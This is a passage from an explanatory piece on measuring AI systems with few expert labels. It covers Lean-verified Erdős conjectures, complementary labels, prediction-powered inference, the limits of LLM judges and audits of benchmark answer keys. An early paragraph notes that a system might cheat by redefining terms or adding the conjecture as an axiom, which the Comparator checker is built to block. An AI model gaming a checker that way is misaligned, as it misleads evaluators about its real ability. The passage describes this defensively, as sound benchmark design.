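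Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark has 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, and a system must prove or disprove each one in Lean. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. Fifty of the formal statements came from an existing public library. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked that they matched the original problems. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that its staff are not Lean experts and that some statements may contain errors.

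A system might also try to cheat to get a high score, for example by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or by adding the conjecture as an axiom. The benchmark therefore uses a separate checker, Comparator, which keeps its own copy of the statement and every definition it depends on, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. Users still have to trust Comparator and the kernel. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that Lean has had at least one *soundness bug*, a fault that could let it accept a false statement.

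Marking answers to these questions takes almost no expert time. By contrast, the second batch of First Proof needed thirty referees for 39 submissions, and testing a new system would need another round of refereeing. For the Erdős problems, Bloom's work on the statements can be reused for every system tested later. In the first run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures within a budget of $300 per conjecture, and four other models resolved none.

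Those scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a system can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in an 18-page paper, the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the paper cited a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised. An accepted Lean proof is therefore excellent evidence that an argument is correct, but a system's failure to produce one says little about whether its argument is wrong.

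OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October and withdrew three of them a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction on which the other two depended. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena, but none of those three did. This is consistent with formal checking catching such errors, although three papers are too few to prove it.

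Lean code that compiles doesn't guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been proved, either. In a passage that the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had described the files only as Lean code that went with the papers. Labeling a main theorem as proved because the paper had compiling code would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

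Comparing two statements is far quicker than refereeing a proof, but it requires someone who can read both. Xena also recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's release.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some answers can be checked only later, against an event or a test result. A forecast comes true or doesn't, a biopsy confirms or rules out a tumour, and a DNA test identifies a springtail. The evaluators record the system's answer, wait, and use the outcome as the label.

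The contributor of the M23 problem made a forecast of this kind, putting the probability that it was solvable as stated at 95% to 99%. The problem was in the pilot version of Open Problems, which was already out by late February 2026, and Huang and colleagues' solution is dated 8 August, so the label took more than five months to arrive. One success is little evidence of the contributor's skill at forecasting, since somebody who had said 60% would have been right too. If no such polynomial existed, the forecast would have remained unresolved unless somebody proved that there wasn't one.

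It is more useful to collect many such questions at once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 Erdős problems had solutions by 29 October. A team that had asked several systems in August whether each conjecture was true could have marked a quarter of their answers within three months. Outcomes can also correct experts. GPT-6 Astra disproved one of these conjectures, which Erdős posed in 1931, so an answer key based on his opinion would have been wrong.

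However, the 17 are the problems that someone managed to solve quickly rather than a random quarter, so a system's accuracy on them may not carry over to the other 51. Medicine has a similar difficulty. Doctors order a biopsy mainly when they already suspect disease, so patients who look healthy rarely get a definite outcome, and disease that everyone missed stays out of the data.

An outcome may also answer a slightly different question from the one the evaluators asked. Ebadian and colleagues note that some disputes between two research designs can't be settled on paper and may require running both experiments. But a badly designed experiment can reach the right conclusion by luck, so a single run wouldn't necessarily show which design was sounder.

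Outcome labels are also useful only for a limited time, because later models may learn a solution in training once it is public. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest comparing models only on conjectures that were still open at every model's training cutoff, but this leaves fewer test questions as more conjectures are resolved.

### What checkable questions leave out

All these methods select questions because they are easy to settle, so the questions may not be typical of what experts judge. Epoch AI acknowledges that Open Problems leans towards combinatorics and number theory, and that AI may be especially well suited to problems with checkable answers. Lean covers more of mathematics, but only problems that can be stated using definitions already in its library or short additions to them. The choice of problems also reflects Bloom's and Erdős's tastes, and seven of the 68 are about one kind of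 number set.

Experts do much more than check correctness. First Proof's referees also considered novelty, writing quality and citation accuracy, and a Lean proof provides no label for any of these. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts can need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of known ones, even when the proof is certainly right. Epoch AI has dropped two problems from its other benchmark after deciding that solutions would not be notable enough, which no verifier could have determined.

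The size of this bias is hard to know from the checkable questions alone. Suppose they make up 20% of the work a team cares about, and a system gets 80% of them right. Its accuracy on all the work could be anywhere from 16%, if it fails everything else, to 96%, if it gets everything else right. More checkable questions would make the figure for the 20% more precise but would not narrow that range. Having the few available experts label even a small random sample of the other 80% would narrow it considerably.

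## Estimating a model's score when experts can label only part of the data

A small random sample can be very useful because many evaluations need a reliable average, not a reliable label for every item. For example, a team choosing between two systems that identify springtails from photographs mainly needs to know how often each is right. If a specialist checks a random sample of 100 answers from one system and accepts 70, that system's accuracy is probably between 61% and 79%, whether the test contains a thousand photographs or a million.

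That range is wide, and halving it takes four times as many expert labels. A team can instead ask the experts an easier question, or add cheap labels from a language model and use the expert labels to measure how far off the model's are. Neither approach helps someone who wants to publish a correct label for every item.

### Asking experts which answer is wrong

Suppose each photograph shows a springtail from one of four families, and each of four specialists knows only one family. None of them can label the whole test, but each can say "that isn't one of mine". Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, turn these rejections into an estimate of accuracy. A rejection is a *complementary label*, which names an option that is wrong instead of the one that is right. The procedure has four steps:

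1. The team writes items with *K* options, each belonging to one specialist's field.
2. For each item, it picks one of the *K* specialists at random and asks only whether the answer is the option in their field.
3. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" gives a complementary label.
4. On the items with complementary labels, the team counts how often the system avoided the rejected option.

Let *A* be the system's accuracy and *q* the rate at which it avoids the rejected option. When the system is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the rejected option is equally likely to be any of them, so it avoids the rejected one with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1). Therefore

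*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1)

and solving for *A* gives

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options (*K* = 4) and *q* = 0.90, accuracy *A* is 3 × 0.90 − 2 = 0.70. But multiplying *q* by 3 triples its sampling error. The standard error is about 0.052 with 300 complementary labels, compared with 0.026 with 300 full labels. To match the standard error of the full labels, the team would need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* ≈ 3.9 times as many complementary labels, or about 1,160.

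The "yes" answers make the estimate more precise. Asking 400 questions of this kind should produce about 100 confirmations and 300 rejections. Yin and colleagues combine the two resulting estimates, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance. In this example, the standard error falls to 0.034, about what 178 full labels would give. This method is useful when nobody can supply full labels, but it is a poor choice if a single specialist could have named the family in the same time.

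The specialist must be picked at random. If the team instead asks experts to reject the most plausible wrong option, the formula can give a badly wrong estimate. For example, a system that is right 70% of the time and otherwise always chooses that option would avoid it 70% of the time, but the formula would put its accuracy at 10%.

Yin and colleagues tried the method on Japanese financial reports, sorted by the company's industry (16 in all), and on medical abstracts, sorted by type of disease. The table gives the estimated accuracy, with its standard deviation in brackets. The estimates in the middle column used *K* − 1 times as many labels as those in the first.

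| | Full labels | Complementary labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reports (496) | 19.4% (7.1) | 10.8% (16.5) | 18.0% (6.5) |
| Financial reports (3,269) | 21.7% (2.9) | 26.6% (5.9) | 22.6% (2.6) |
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% (1.0) | 68.8% (1.1) | 69.7% (0.7) |

Complementary labels did well on the medical abstracts but were very noisy on the financial reports, where there were many options and the system was usually wrong. Combining both kinds of label gave the steadiest estimate each time.

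However, no doctor or financial analyst took part. The researchers generated the rejections from existing answer keys, so every rejection was as accurate as the key. The results confirm the arithmetic, but they don't show that real specialists can reliably rule out their own field. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that biased or uncertain experts could be a problem and leave it for later work.

A rough calculation suggests that false rejections could be a serious problem. A specialist could naturally reject an unusual member of the springtail family they study. Suppose specialists wrongly reject the correct option 10% of the time and make no other mistakes. With four options, only about 3% of rejections are then false, but the estimate for a system with 70% accuracy drops to 64%, and a perfect system appears to score 90%. Adding options doesn't reduce the error. With 16 options, fewer than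 1% of rejections are false, but the formula multiplies *q* by 15, so a perfect system still appears to score 90%. If the specialists' mistakes fall only on items that the system also gets wrong, the estimate is slightly too high instead.

### Correcting a judge with a few expert labels

Complementary labels still need a specialist for every option. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one source of expert labels and a cheap rater such as an LLM judge. The judge labels everything, and the experts label a random sample. Counting "correct" as 1 and "incorrect" as 0, the estimate is

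the judge's average on the items without expert labels + the average of (expert label − judge's label) on the items with them

Suppose the judge accepts 78% of 5,000 answers. Experts check another 100 and accept 70 of them, while the judge accepts 75 of the same 100. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore about 5 points too high, and the estimate is 78% − 5% = 73%. This is higher than the experts' 70% because the judge accepted a smaller share of the 100 answers than of the 5,000, which suggests that the 100 were slightly worse than usual.

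The estimate is right on average even if the judge is badly biased, because the expert sample measures the bias. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise, not systematically wrong. With *n* expert labels and *N* other judged items, the variance is

Var(judge's label) / *N* + Var(judge's label − expert label) / *n*

A large *N* makes the first term tiny. The second depends on how often the judge and the experts differ, and only more expert labels or a better judge can reduce it.

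The gain can be expressed as an *effective sample size*, which *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) defines as the number of expert labels that would give an equally narrow confidence interval without the judge. The table assumes 100 expert labels, 5,000 other judged items, a system with 70% accuracy, and a judge that wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects.

| Judge's agreement with experts | Effective sample size | With the best weight on the judge |
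|---|---|---|
| 75% | 83 | 119 |
| 85% | 136 | 168 |
| 95% | 387 | 418 |

With 75% agreement, plain PPI is worse than using the expert labels alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by multiplying the judge's labels by a weight λ wherever they appear in the formula. A weight of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 uses only the expert labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. The last column uses the best possible weight. A real team would have to estimate that weight from its few expert labels, which would add some noise.

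Very small samples are therefore risky. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package that does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels. Meeting this practical cut-off does not guarantee useful results. At 70% accuracy, an estimate from 15 labels alone has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

Arawjo's more important warning is against skipping the correction. Researchers often check that a judge agrees well with people, then run significance tests on its raw scores. In his simulations, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". High agreement doesn't rule out a small, consistent bias towards one system, and when the judge has little random error, that bias can look statistically significant.

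*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a different correction, based on the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of correct answers it accepts) and *specificity* (the share of incorrect answers it rejects). If these are 0.90 and 0.70, a system with accuracy *A* will get a raw score of 0.90*A* + 0.30(1 − *A*), so a raw score of 0.78 means an accuracy of 0.80.

Reusing these rates for every new system would save a lot of expert time, but it can make the accuracy estimates wrong. Suppose a new system, also 80% accurate, makes more persuasive mistakes, so the judge accepts half of its wrong answers instead of 30%. Its raw score would be 0.82, and correcting that score with the old rates would give an estimated accuracy of 0.87. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that anyone who shares one set of error rates across models justify doing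 so. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lets the rates differ between kinds of output, which helps only if the team knows which kinds matter.

PPI avoids this assumption when experts label each system's own answers. This takes no extra expert work if the task has fixed options, such as naming the species in a photograph. Experts can label 100 photographs once, and the team can score every later system against those labels. For proofs or medical advice, each new system produces new answers that experts have to read.

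### Why a judge can at most double the labels at the frontier

The judge in the table was better at the task than the system it graded, but there may be no such judge for the newest systems. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the judge's labels are correct no more often than the system's answers are, using the judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert labels. This limit holds however many items the judge labels and whatever method the team uses to correct those labels.

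Suppose a system's answers are right 90% of the time, and so are the judge's labels. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects every wrong answer, which is 10% of the total, and its only mistakes are to reject good answers that make up another 10%. Half of its rejections are then wrong, and those rejections are the team's only sign of where the system failed. In this case, adding the judge's labels to 100 expert labels gives an estimate at most as precise as 180 expert labels would give alone. If the judge's mistakes are evenly split between rejecting good answers and accepting bad ones, that maximum falls to 125.

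In general, the largest possible gain is a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the correct ones. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half under these conditions:

- The judge's labels are correct at least half of the time, but no more often than the system's answers.
- Experts label items picked at random.
- The estimate has to be unbiased, and it uses only the labels, not a model of which kinds of item the judge gets wrong.
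- Each label is either "correct" or "incorrect". For PPI, the researchers prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities.

The condition depends on how the judge compares with the system, so better judges don't remove the limit if systems improve as quickly. If a specialist can label 50 answers from a leading system, adding an LLM judge gives at best the precision of 100 labels. This is useful, but it doesn't solve the shortage of experts. For a system with 90% accuracy, it reduces the standard error from 4.2 points to 3 at best, which is still too large to separate two systems that are three points apart.

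High agreement doesn't guarantee even this much, because a judge that accepts 90% of this system's answers at random would still usually agree with the experts. When Dorner and colleagues tested real judges on MMLU, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two chatbot replies, the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it.

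More recent figures are not obviously better. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers 68.3% of the time. If GPT-5.2 and people choose each answer about equally often, ρ² is only 0.13, and unlimited GPT-5.2 judgments would make 100 human labels as informative as about 116. The study trains a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, so that the estimate can rely on the judge mainly in those cases. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge needs a ρ² of at least 0.4 to be worthwhile and is too poor to use below 0.2. Even a ρ² of 0.4 increases the effective number of human labels by at most 67%.

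Using many judges may raise the correlation somewhat. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) used a small labelled set to estimate how much to trust each judge, and found that combining all 38 available judges predicted the correct labels better than keeping only one from each model family. The improvement was small, which fits Kohli's finding that judges share many of their errors.

The limit doesn't apply when marking an answer is easier than producing it, or when the system under test is weak. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, for example, the maximum gain rises to a factor of four. Evaluators usually make marking easier by giving the judge better instructions or a reference answer.

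### Judges built from expert standards

Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, puts experts' reasoning into the judge's instructions. As *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes, it builds a judge of news answers in several stages:

1. Interviewers show senior experts real AI answers and ask what they noticed, what they compared it with, and what would have changed their minds.
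2. A small group turns the recurring patterns into a *rubric*, a written set of marking standards with a rating scale for each.
3. Other experts apply the rubric independently. If Krippendorff's alpha is below 0.67, the group looks for ambiguous wording and revises it.
4. Engineers adjust the judge until it reproduces the experts' labels as well as it can. The rubric stays fixed at this stage, so nobody can change what a label means to suit the judge.
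5. They test the judge on answers that they did not use to adjust it.

In the final test, two experts' agreement on whether an answer was politically neutral had an alpha of 0.72. Against the adjudicated labels, the judge's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of relevant cases it finds, was 0.86. For sorting cited sources into six types, the experts' alpha was 0.83 and the judge's F1 was 0.81, or 0.75 with all types weighted equally.

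Forum AI also compared its judge of source quality with judges that two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, had designed without expert help. On identifying bad sources, the expert-based judge had a kappa of 0.79 with the experts, against 0.03 and 0.30 for the other two. The paper credits the experts' reasoning, but the test doesn't isolate its effect, because the coding agents got only a minimal description of the task and no labelled examples. The experts had defined "bad" to include commercial, informal and state-controlled sources, and giving the agents a one-paragraph definition might have closed much of the gap.

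The expert-based judge was also much weaker on whole answers than on single sources. Its scores for an answer's overall sourcing correlated at only 0.37 with the experts' scores, though this was still better than the alternatives' 0.14 and 0.16. A team comparing systems on sourcing would depend on these whole-answer scores.

So a rubric can produce a more useful judge, but the judge's average score still needs correcting. The team can use expert labels for this too, but not the ones it used to adjust the judge. The judge will do unusually well on those, so the correction would be too small.

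### When the judge already has the answer

Comparing an answer with a reference solution should be much easier than solving the problem. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Omni-MATH came with its own judge, Omni-Judge, a small model trained to compare final answers with the reference.

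A mathematician read all the problems, edited 647 and tagged 247 as unsuitable for this kind of marking, for example because they asked for a proof or depended on a missing picture. The cleaned version is called Omni-MATH-2. Five models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems, and both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini marked the answers.

| | Marked by Omni-Judge | Marked by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
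| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Changing the judge moved Gemini 3 Pro from third place to first. Omni-Judge scored it 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 3.3 points lower on the easiest quarter. Kimi K2 Thinking's total hardly changed. Applying the same correction to all five models would therefore have left the ranking wrong, which is good evidence that a judge's errors should be measured separately for each model.

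Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 answers by GPT-5 on which the judges disagreed. In 14 cases the problem or the reference answer was faulty. In the others, Omni-Judge made 96.4% of the judging errors, mostly by treating equal expressions as different. In one case it rejected (3 + √93)/6 when the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6.

The 96.4% applies only to answers on which the judges disagreed, which made up only 8% of GPT-5's answers, so it doesn't mean that Omni-Judge is nearly always wrong. Checking only disagreements also misses mistakes the judges share, as the Thai eye study showed. For example, GPT-5 correctly pointed out that 28 of the tagged problems could not be solved without a missing picture or table, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 of them wrong. The random sample that PPI requires would pick up such cases if they were common.

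### Which items to give the experts

The safest option is to use a truly random procedure to choose which items the experts label. If experts pick the items themselves, they may skip the hard ones, where the judge probably makes more mistakes, and the correction will be too small.

A team can get a better estimate by using the judge's labels before the experts start. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a system's answers and rejects 20%. The team doesn't know it, but experts would mark 90% of the accepted answers and 20% of the rejected ones correct, so the true accuracy is 76%. The team can get expert labels for 100 answers from a very large set.

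| Choice of items | Accepted answers checked | Rejected answers checked | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 80 | About 20 | 100 |
| Proportional | Exactly 80 | Exactly 20 | 175 |
| Best possible | 75 | 25 | 178 |
| Based on an overconfident judge | 46 | 54 | 133 |

In the *proportional* design, the team samples each group in proportion to its size, then weights each group's expert results by the same proportions. Statisticians call this *stratified sampling*. It helps because it prevents the sample from containing too many or too few rejected answers by chance. In this example, well-tuned PPI on a random sample would also give an effective sample size of 175. It uses the same information in a different way, so combining the two methods would add nothing.

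The last two rows use *targeted* choice, in which experts label more answers from the groups where their verdicts vary most. The team doesn't know this variation in advance and may estimate it from the judge's confidence. In the last row, the judge's confidence is 99% for the answers it accepts, so the team checks few of them and gets a worse estimate than with the proportional design.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in real data. They took fully human-labelled datasets, revealed about a quarter of the labels, and measured how closely each design estimated the average of all the labels. For preferences between chatbot answers, random sampling gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than proportional sampling from ten groups with similar judge scores. For one system that answered questions with citations, random sampling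 made the error almost three times as high. With proportional sampling, even the best possible fixed PPI-style correction reduced the error by only a further 1% to 5%.

The effect of targeting was much less predictable. It helped with 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, but the results ranged from halving the error to raising it by 72%. In the worst case, the automatic scorer had near-total confidence in the answers it rated highest, so the design selected five of them for checking instead of 25, but people had accepted only 77% of those answers.

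Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling and a plain weighted average of the human labels. This is sensible advice for teams with few experts, though they should divide the data into fewer groups. With 100 labels, using ten score bins for each task type left most groups in one dataset with only two labels, and five bins worked better. The researchers also found that a design that estimated individual systems' scores more accurately didn't always pick the best system more often.

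Targeting makes more sense when the team has good evidence about where the judge fails. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes collecting more human reviews for the kinds of item on which the judge predicts people's ratings poorly, and gives a way to calculate how many reviews a study needs. The final average must correct for the uneven selection. If experts check one in ten easy answers and half of the hard ones, each easy label should count ten times and each hard label twice. Otherwise the hard answers will count too much and make the score too low.

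Some newer designs use earlier labels to choose which item to label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for ranking models, using earlier preferences to help decide which pair of models people compare next. Ordinary confidence intervals assume that earlier labels don't affect which items are chosen. When Liu and colleagues used a first batch of labels to plan the second and then pooled the two, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

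### When the expert labels are wrong

All of these estimators treat the expert's label as correct, so the expert's mistakes carry over into the estimated score. If experts give the wrong verdict on a random 5% of answers, a system with 95% accuracy will appear to score 90.5%. Adding judged items will narrow the confidence interval around 90.5%. When the judge is right and the expert is wrong, PPI counts the disagreement as the judge's error and adjusts the score in the wrong direction.

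With 100 expert labels, the standard error for this system is about 2 to 3 points, while the experts' mistakes shift the score by 4.5 points. Another hundred labels from the same specialist would reduce the standard error but not the shift. The team would probably gain more by having someone recheck the first hundred, especially since audits of expert-written answer keys have often found error rates above 5%.

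## Rechecking an answer key after it has been written

Rechecks of two well-known benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, found faults in far more than 5% of the questions, even though specialists had written them and other specialists had reviewed them. Estimates of the share of faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam range from 15% to 46%, depending on who checked and what they counted.

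### How errors got into Humanity's Last Exam

In the original review, described in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors had to show that leading AI models failed their question. Expert reviewers then rated the questions in two rounds, and after publication a bug bounty invited the public to report mistakes. Reviewers did not have to verify a contributor's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. A question that the best models get wrong may well take an expert longer than that to check, so reviewers probably accepted many answers on the contributor's word.

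Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of wrong keys, because questions with wrong keys easily pass this filter. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models can answer 80% of the 95 sound ones. The filter keeps the 19 sound questions that models fail and all 5 with wrong keys, so 5 of the 24 questions in the finished test, or 21%, have wrong keys. If models can answer 90% of the sound questions, the share is 34%, so the problem gets worse as models improve.

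FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its agent on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found some of the answers in the key puzzling. It checked them using human review and AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In July 2025 it reported that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers to the text-only questions in those fields (95% interval ±3.7 points).

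Some of these errors look fairly clear. One question asks how long a single-dose ampule of medicine stays usable after opening in a sterile environment, and the key's answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the US pharmacy standard as setting that limit for vials only, and an independent expert agreed that the right answer is to use an ampule immediately.

Other cases are more debatable. The key gives oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. FutureHouse objects that scientists have made only five atoms of it and never measured its properties, and that it may be neither a gas nor noble. But oganesson is in the same column of the periodic table as the noble gases, so the contributor could defend the answer.

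### Why the estimates differ

Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and put expert disagreement at about 18%. The figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider closer to FutureHouse's method. Zhai and colleagues, who produced the corrected version called HLE-Verified, found 668 of the 2,500 questions sound as written, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689.

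| Who checked | Questions | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published evidence contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Expert disagreement | 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert dissents | 25% |
| Phan and colleagues | The test as a whole | Expert disagreement | 15.4% |
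| Zhai and colleagues | The test as a whole | Question, answer or explanation needed repair | 46% |
| Zhai and colleagues | The test as a whole | Still unresolved | 28% |

The share of questions that a review flags can depend heavily on how many objections it takes to flag one. Suppose 20% of the answers in a key are wrong and three experts review each question. Each expert objects to 60% of the wrong answers and, by mistake, to 5% of the right ones. If one objection is enough to flag a question, the review will flag 30% of the questions. If it takes two, the review will flag 14%. A reader who saw only one of these figures couldn't tell whether it was higher or lower than the true error rate.

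The reviewers also looked for different problems, expert disagreement in one case and contradiction by a publication in the other, and an answer can have either problem without the other. FutureHouse sells a tool that scores lower when the keys are wrong, while Phan and colleagues were defending their own test, so each had some reason to prefer the figure it reported. Still, 25% and 29% are close enough that the two sides seem to disagree more about how to count than about the questions.

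The 46% is the least comparable figure because Zhai and colleagues also repaired explanations, which don't affect scores. Their main results don't include the number of questions that needed only that repair, but their scores allow an estimate. On text-only questions, the corrections raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 7.78 points overall and by 29.94 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If the whole gain came from those changed questions, they made up 7.78 / 29.94 = 26% of the text-only questions. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

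Roughly a quarter of the questions had a fault that could affect marking, which is much closer to the other estimates. This figure includes faults other than wrong keys. In computer science, for example, 95% of the faults in question wording were errors of notation or terminology that obscured the meaning.

We shouldn't count the 689 unresolved questions (28%) as errors either, because they mostly reflect a shortage of suitable experts. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought reviewers could reliably settle what was correct. Questions in other fields, such as engineering and the humanities, therefore had little chance of being repaired if they failed the initial check. In engineering and the humanities, about three quarters of the answers that didn't pass were "uncertain", and hardly any of the remaining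 issues were provable errors.

### How a question got repaired, and what that did to scores

HLE-Verified is probably the most thorough recheck of a benchmark of this kind. It had two stages:

1. Outside experts judged the question, answer and explanation separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and internal experts looked at both kinds of evidence. A question passed only if there was positive evidence that it was sound.
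2. For questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, with AI models suggesting others. Internal experts then chose or combined the proposals, keeping as close as possible to what the question was meant to test.

Most of the faulty answers were simply wrong, with the share ranging from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. But a corrected answer can be disputed too. For example, in one technique, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. One question was what fraction of the drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips can round numbers differently in the two roles. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who took the question to be about real hardware could reasonably prefer the original.

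The corrections raised the seven models' overall scores by about 8 to 11 points and made the models look less overconfident. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, because its confident, correct answers had often been marked wrong.

Every model scored higher on the repaired questions than on the corrected test as a whole. GPT-5.2, for example, got 52.5% of the repaired questions right, against 43.3% overall. One explanation is that these questions were never very hard and passed the original filter only because their keys were wrong. Another is that AI models helped write the repairs, so the new answers lean towards what models tend to say. Both could be true, and the scores can't distinguish between them. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models,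 but Qwen3-Max's gain was in the middle of the range, so there is no obvious sign that the repairs favoured it.

### FrontierMath, from 1 in 20 to 42%

The problems in FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 have known answers, often very large numbers, that a program can check. More than 60 mathematicians helped create the benchmark, and other experts reviewed each problem. In November 2024, Epoch AI reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors needing correction in about 1 problem in 20.

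In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were believed to be valid. A human review followed, and the June release notes in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* list 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, which together make up 42% of the 350 problems in the old version.

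Faults were about as common in Tier 4, the hardest group, as in the other groups (19 of 50 problems, against 128 of 300), but they were much harder to repair. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only 5 of the 128 in the other groups.

The later figure is eight times the original estimate, but the two may not measure the same thing. Epoch AI added problems between the reviews, including all of Tier 4, and it does not break down the 147 changes by type of fault. Some may have been small clarifications that a reviewer in 2024 would have let pass. The May figure is a better comparison because it covers only fatal errors, but it dates from before the human review was complete.

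Earlier fixes show that different faults need different remedies. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 one Tier 4 problem was found to have a faulty marking program. Epoch AI re-marked the answers it had saved, and five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gained credit. Another problem had a faulty statement, so the models had to attempt the corrected version. Epoch AI reran only those that had already scored above 10% on Tier 4, which saved money but meant that lower-scoring models could not gain a point.

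It also found a mistake in the wording of a public problem. Several models had been giving the correct 12-digit answer to the problem as written. When models agree on a number that long and it differs from the key, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so looking for this kind of agreement is an easy way to find problems worth rechecking.

Models scored noticeably higher on the new version, but backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the rankings stayed broadly similar, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam. People who used FrontierMath to compare models were therefore misled less than people who used it to judge how much mathematics AI could do.

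### How little a small recheck proves

Suppose a specialist rechecks 30 randomly chosen items and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, this happens with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the specialist can't rule out that nearly one item in ten is wrong.

In general, a clean recheck of *n* items gives an upper bound that solves

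(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is approximately 3/*n*. This "rule of three" assumes that the specialist notices every error. If the specialist has a 50% chance of noticing each error, the bound doubles.

| Items rechecked, no errors found | Upper bound if the reviewer notices every error | Upper bound if the reviewer notices half |
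|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

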